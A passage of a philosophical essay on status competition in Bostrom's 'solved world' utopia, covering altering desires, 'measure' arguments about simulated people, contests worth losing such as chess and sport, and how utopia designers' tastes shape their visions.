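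In a solved world there would be little useful work to honour, but Bostrom thinks people could still need each other, because someone may want a particular person to do something. If a couple ask their old friend Bill to speak at their wedding, a brilliant speech written by an AI would disappoint them, because they wanted his. This kind of usefulness has the advantage of not ranking people. Bill's brother may be a better speaker, but he couldn't take Bill's place, because the couple want to hear from Bill.

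### Changing the desire itself

Bostrom's solved world would also have the technology to alter human nature, so Ann could use it to stop caring about rank. If Bill stayed as he was, she would no longer buy a showy car and would end at 0 instead of −3, while Bill would buy one and end at 2. Both would be better off, and no tax or agreement would be needed.

But this assumes that rank brings nothing else. If families who fall behind get worse schools, or if officials are rude to people who look poor, Ann would still suffer the consequences, without the feeling that used to warn her. People who stop competing may also lose ground to people who don't. Schwitzgebel argues that a future without competition would be unstable, because one fast-growing lineage would be enough to bring it back. Ann is therefore safest giving up the desire where others can't take anything important from her.

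She might also lose more than she meant to. If she sings, she may practise partly because she wants to keep up with the soprano beside her. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, an article about Bostrom's book, describes Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer is immortal, completely controls his virtual world and is terribly bored, so he gives himself new passions. He goes from higher mathematics to writing operas, and ends up preoccupied with table legs. He always has something to love, but if he can replace opera with table legs, it is hard to believe that opera matters much to him.

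Yudkowsky's advice to go slowly seems right. A cautious programme might start with volunteers, reduce only the pain of having lower status than others, and let the volunteers reverse their decision.

### Whether some people count for more

According to an unusual argument from 2026, a contest for status needn't be zero-sum, because some people may exist more than others. For example, if our world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it might run more copies of Ann than of Bill. People who take such possibilities seriously use the word "measure" for how much a person exists. Suppose Ann has a measure of 2 and Bill has a measure of 1, and that winning is worth 10 and losing −10. If Ann wins, the total weighted by measure is 2 × 10 − 1 × 10 = 10. If Bill wins, it is 1 × 10 − 2 × 10 = −10, so on this argument the world as a whole is better off if Ann wins.

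Ann may then reason that she probably does have the higher measure, since most of what exists belongs to people with high measure. One critic mocked this reasoning by saying it would justify Ann in stealing Bill's pie, and Bill could use the same reasoning to steal hers.

Another difficulty is that any simulation of Ann and Bill's contest has to include both of them. Suppose the simulators run a celebrity a thousand times, each time against a different opponent. He has a thousand times the measure of any one opponent, but each contest contains only one copy of him and one of his opponent. So the argument works only if competitors can exist to different degrees in the same contest, and it is hard to see how two ordinary people could. Even if they could, nobody knows how to determine a person's measure, so the argument wouldn't help anyone design a society. The total would also depend on who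 wins if Ann cares more about winning than Bill does, and we can at least look for evidence of that.

### Contests worth losing

Most of these arrangements are meant to contain competition. But The Economist distinguishes contests that everyone would be better off abandoning from contests that have value in themselves, such as sport.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether people would still enter if they knew they would lose. Ann wouldn't buy a showy car if she knew Bill's would be better, because she would be 3 poorer and still behind. But many club players would happily lose to a chess grandmaster, and most marathon runners know they have no chance of winning. Suppose playing chess is worth 6 to each player, winning adds 5 and losing subtracts 5. The winner gets 11 and the loser gets 1. One player's rank still rises at the other's expense, but the loser is better off than if he hadn't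 played.

The Economist reports that interest in chess has grown since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. So people can enjoy competing with each other even when a machine would beat them all. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom similarly notes that a golfer could carry the ball to each hole by hand, but using a club is part of the goal. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose, and expects that people in a solved world could have as much of it as they liked.

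Rivalry in science is harder to judge. When two teams race to find a treatment for a disease, the team that comes second may get little credit for years of work. Most of its members would have chosen a different problem if they had known they would lose. They still benefit from the treatment like everyone else, perhaps sooner than they would have without the race. But rival teams may also hide their data and do the same work twice. In a solved world, an AI would already have found the treatment, so scientists could race only for pleasure.

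Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. In his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, he imagines that scientists fully understand how genes and training affect weightlifting, so a computer could tell each athlete how much he could lift in two years. The few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect training programme, and one of them would lose the gold medal because he missed a session to go to his mother's funeral. If people had robot bodies, the richest would buy the best one and win. This is a good argument that elite sport would become dull to watch, but it is less convincing for amateurs. Many marathon runners still race even though they can already predict roughly how long they will take and how far behind the winner they will finish.

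Bostrom mentions in passing the idea of zones where utopia doesn't apply, and Alexander likes it for people who need real danger. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could not call on the AI for help. Alexander asks what should happen if the climber, dying at the bottom, shouts that he has changed his mind.

### The designers' own tastes

The pastimes in these utopias are suspiciously refined. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) quotes Bostrom's hope for a culture that would teach people to appreciate "the arts, literature, sports, nature, games, food, and conversation". In Alexander's account, Bostrom's utopians could have the critical powers of Harold Bloom, the American literary scholar, and spend eternity reading the Great Books. Educated people already admire those who live like this. If Bourdieu was right that people mark their social position by their tastes, someone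 who describes the ideal life is also showing readers what sort of person he is. A philosopher who described a paradise of watching television and gloating over the neighbours would lose some of his readers' respect, even if that was exactly what he would enjoy.

Bostrom has noticed the problem. He told Bi that he always finds it "a little bit funny" when philosophers ask what the highest form of human life is and conclude that it is being a philosopher, though he added that they may be right. He also defends pleasures that bring little prestige. He thinks raw pleasure might be the most important single thing in a utopia, and he points out that a cup of tea can be as good on someone's 200th birthday as it was a century earlier.

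Even so, critics have noted how little he says about honour, victory over one's enemies or having countless descendants, all of which many people in the past badly wanted. *Book review* (2024), on the blog Bayesian Investor, also finds him too focused on the present culture's values. But it suggests that some critics of utopia may be afraid of losing their own elite status, so we should be as suspicious of people who dislike utopian visions as of those who propose them.

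Poorer people have imagined paradise differently. Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockayne, where there was always plenty to eat and nobody had to work. Bostrom's interviewer had heard of a tribe that imagined the afterlife as ordinary life with cows that gave more milk, though he wasn't certain the story was true. A wish for more milk isn't an attempt to look sophisticated. But people with full refrigerators don't feel they are in paradise, so what people lack is also a poor guide to what they would enjoy once they had it.

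Observing what people do when they have plenty of time and no audience would be more useful. A designer could build a concert hall and a television room, let everyone use both without recording who went where, and compare the wear on the carpets after ten years to see which room people used more.
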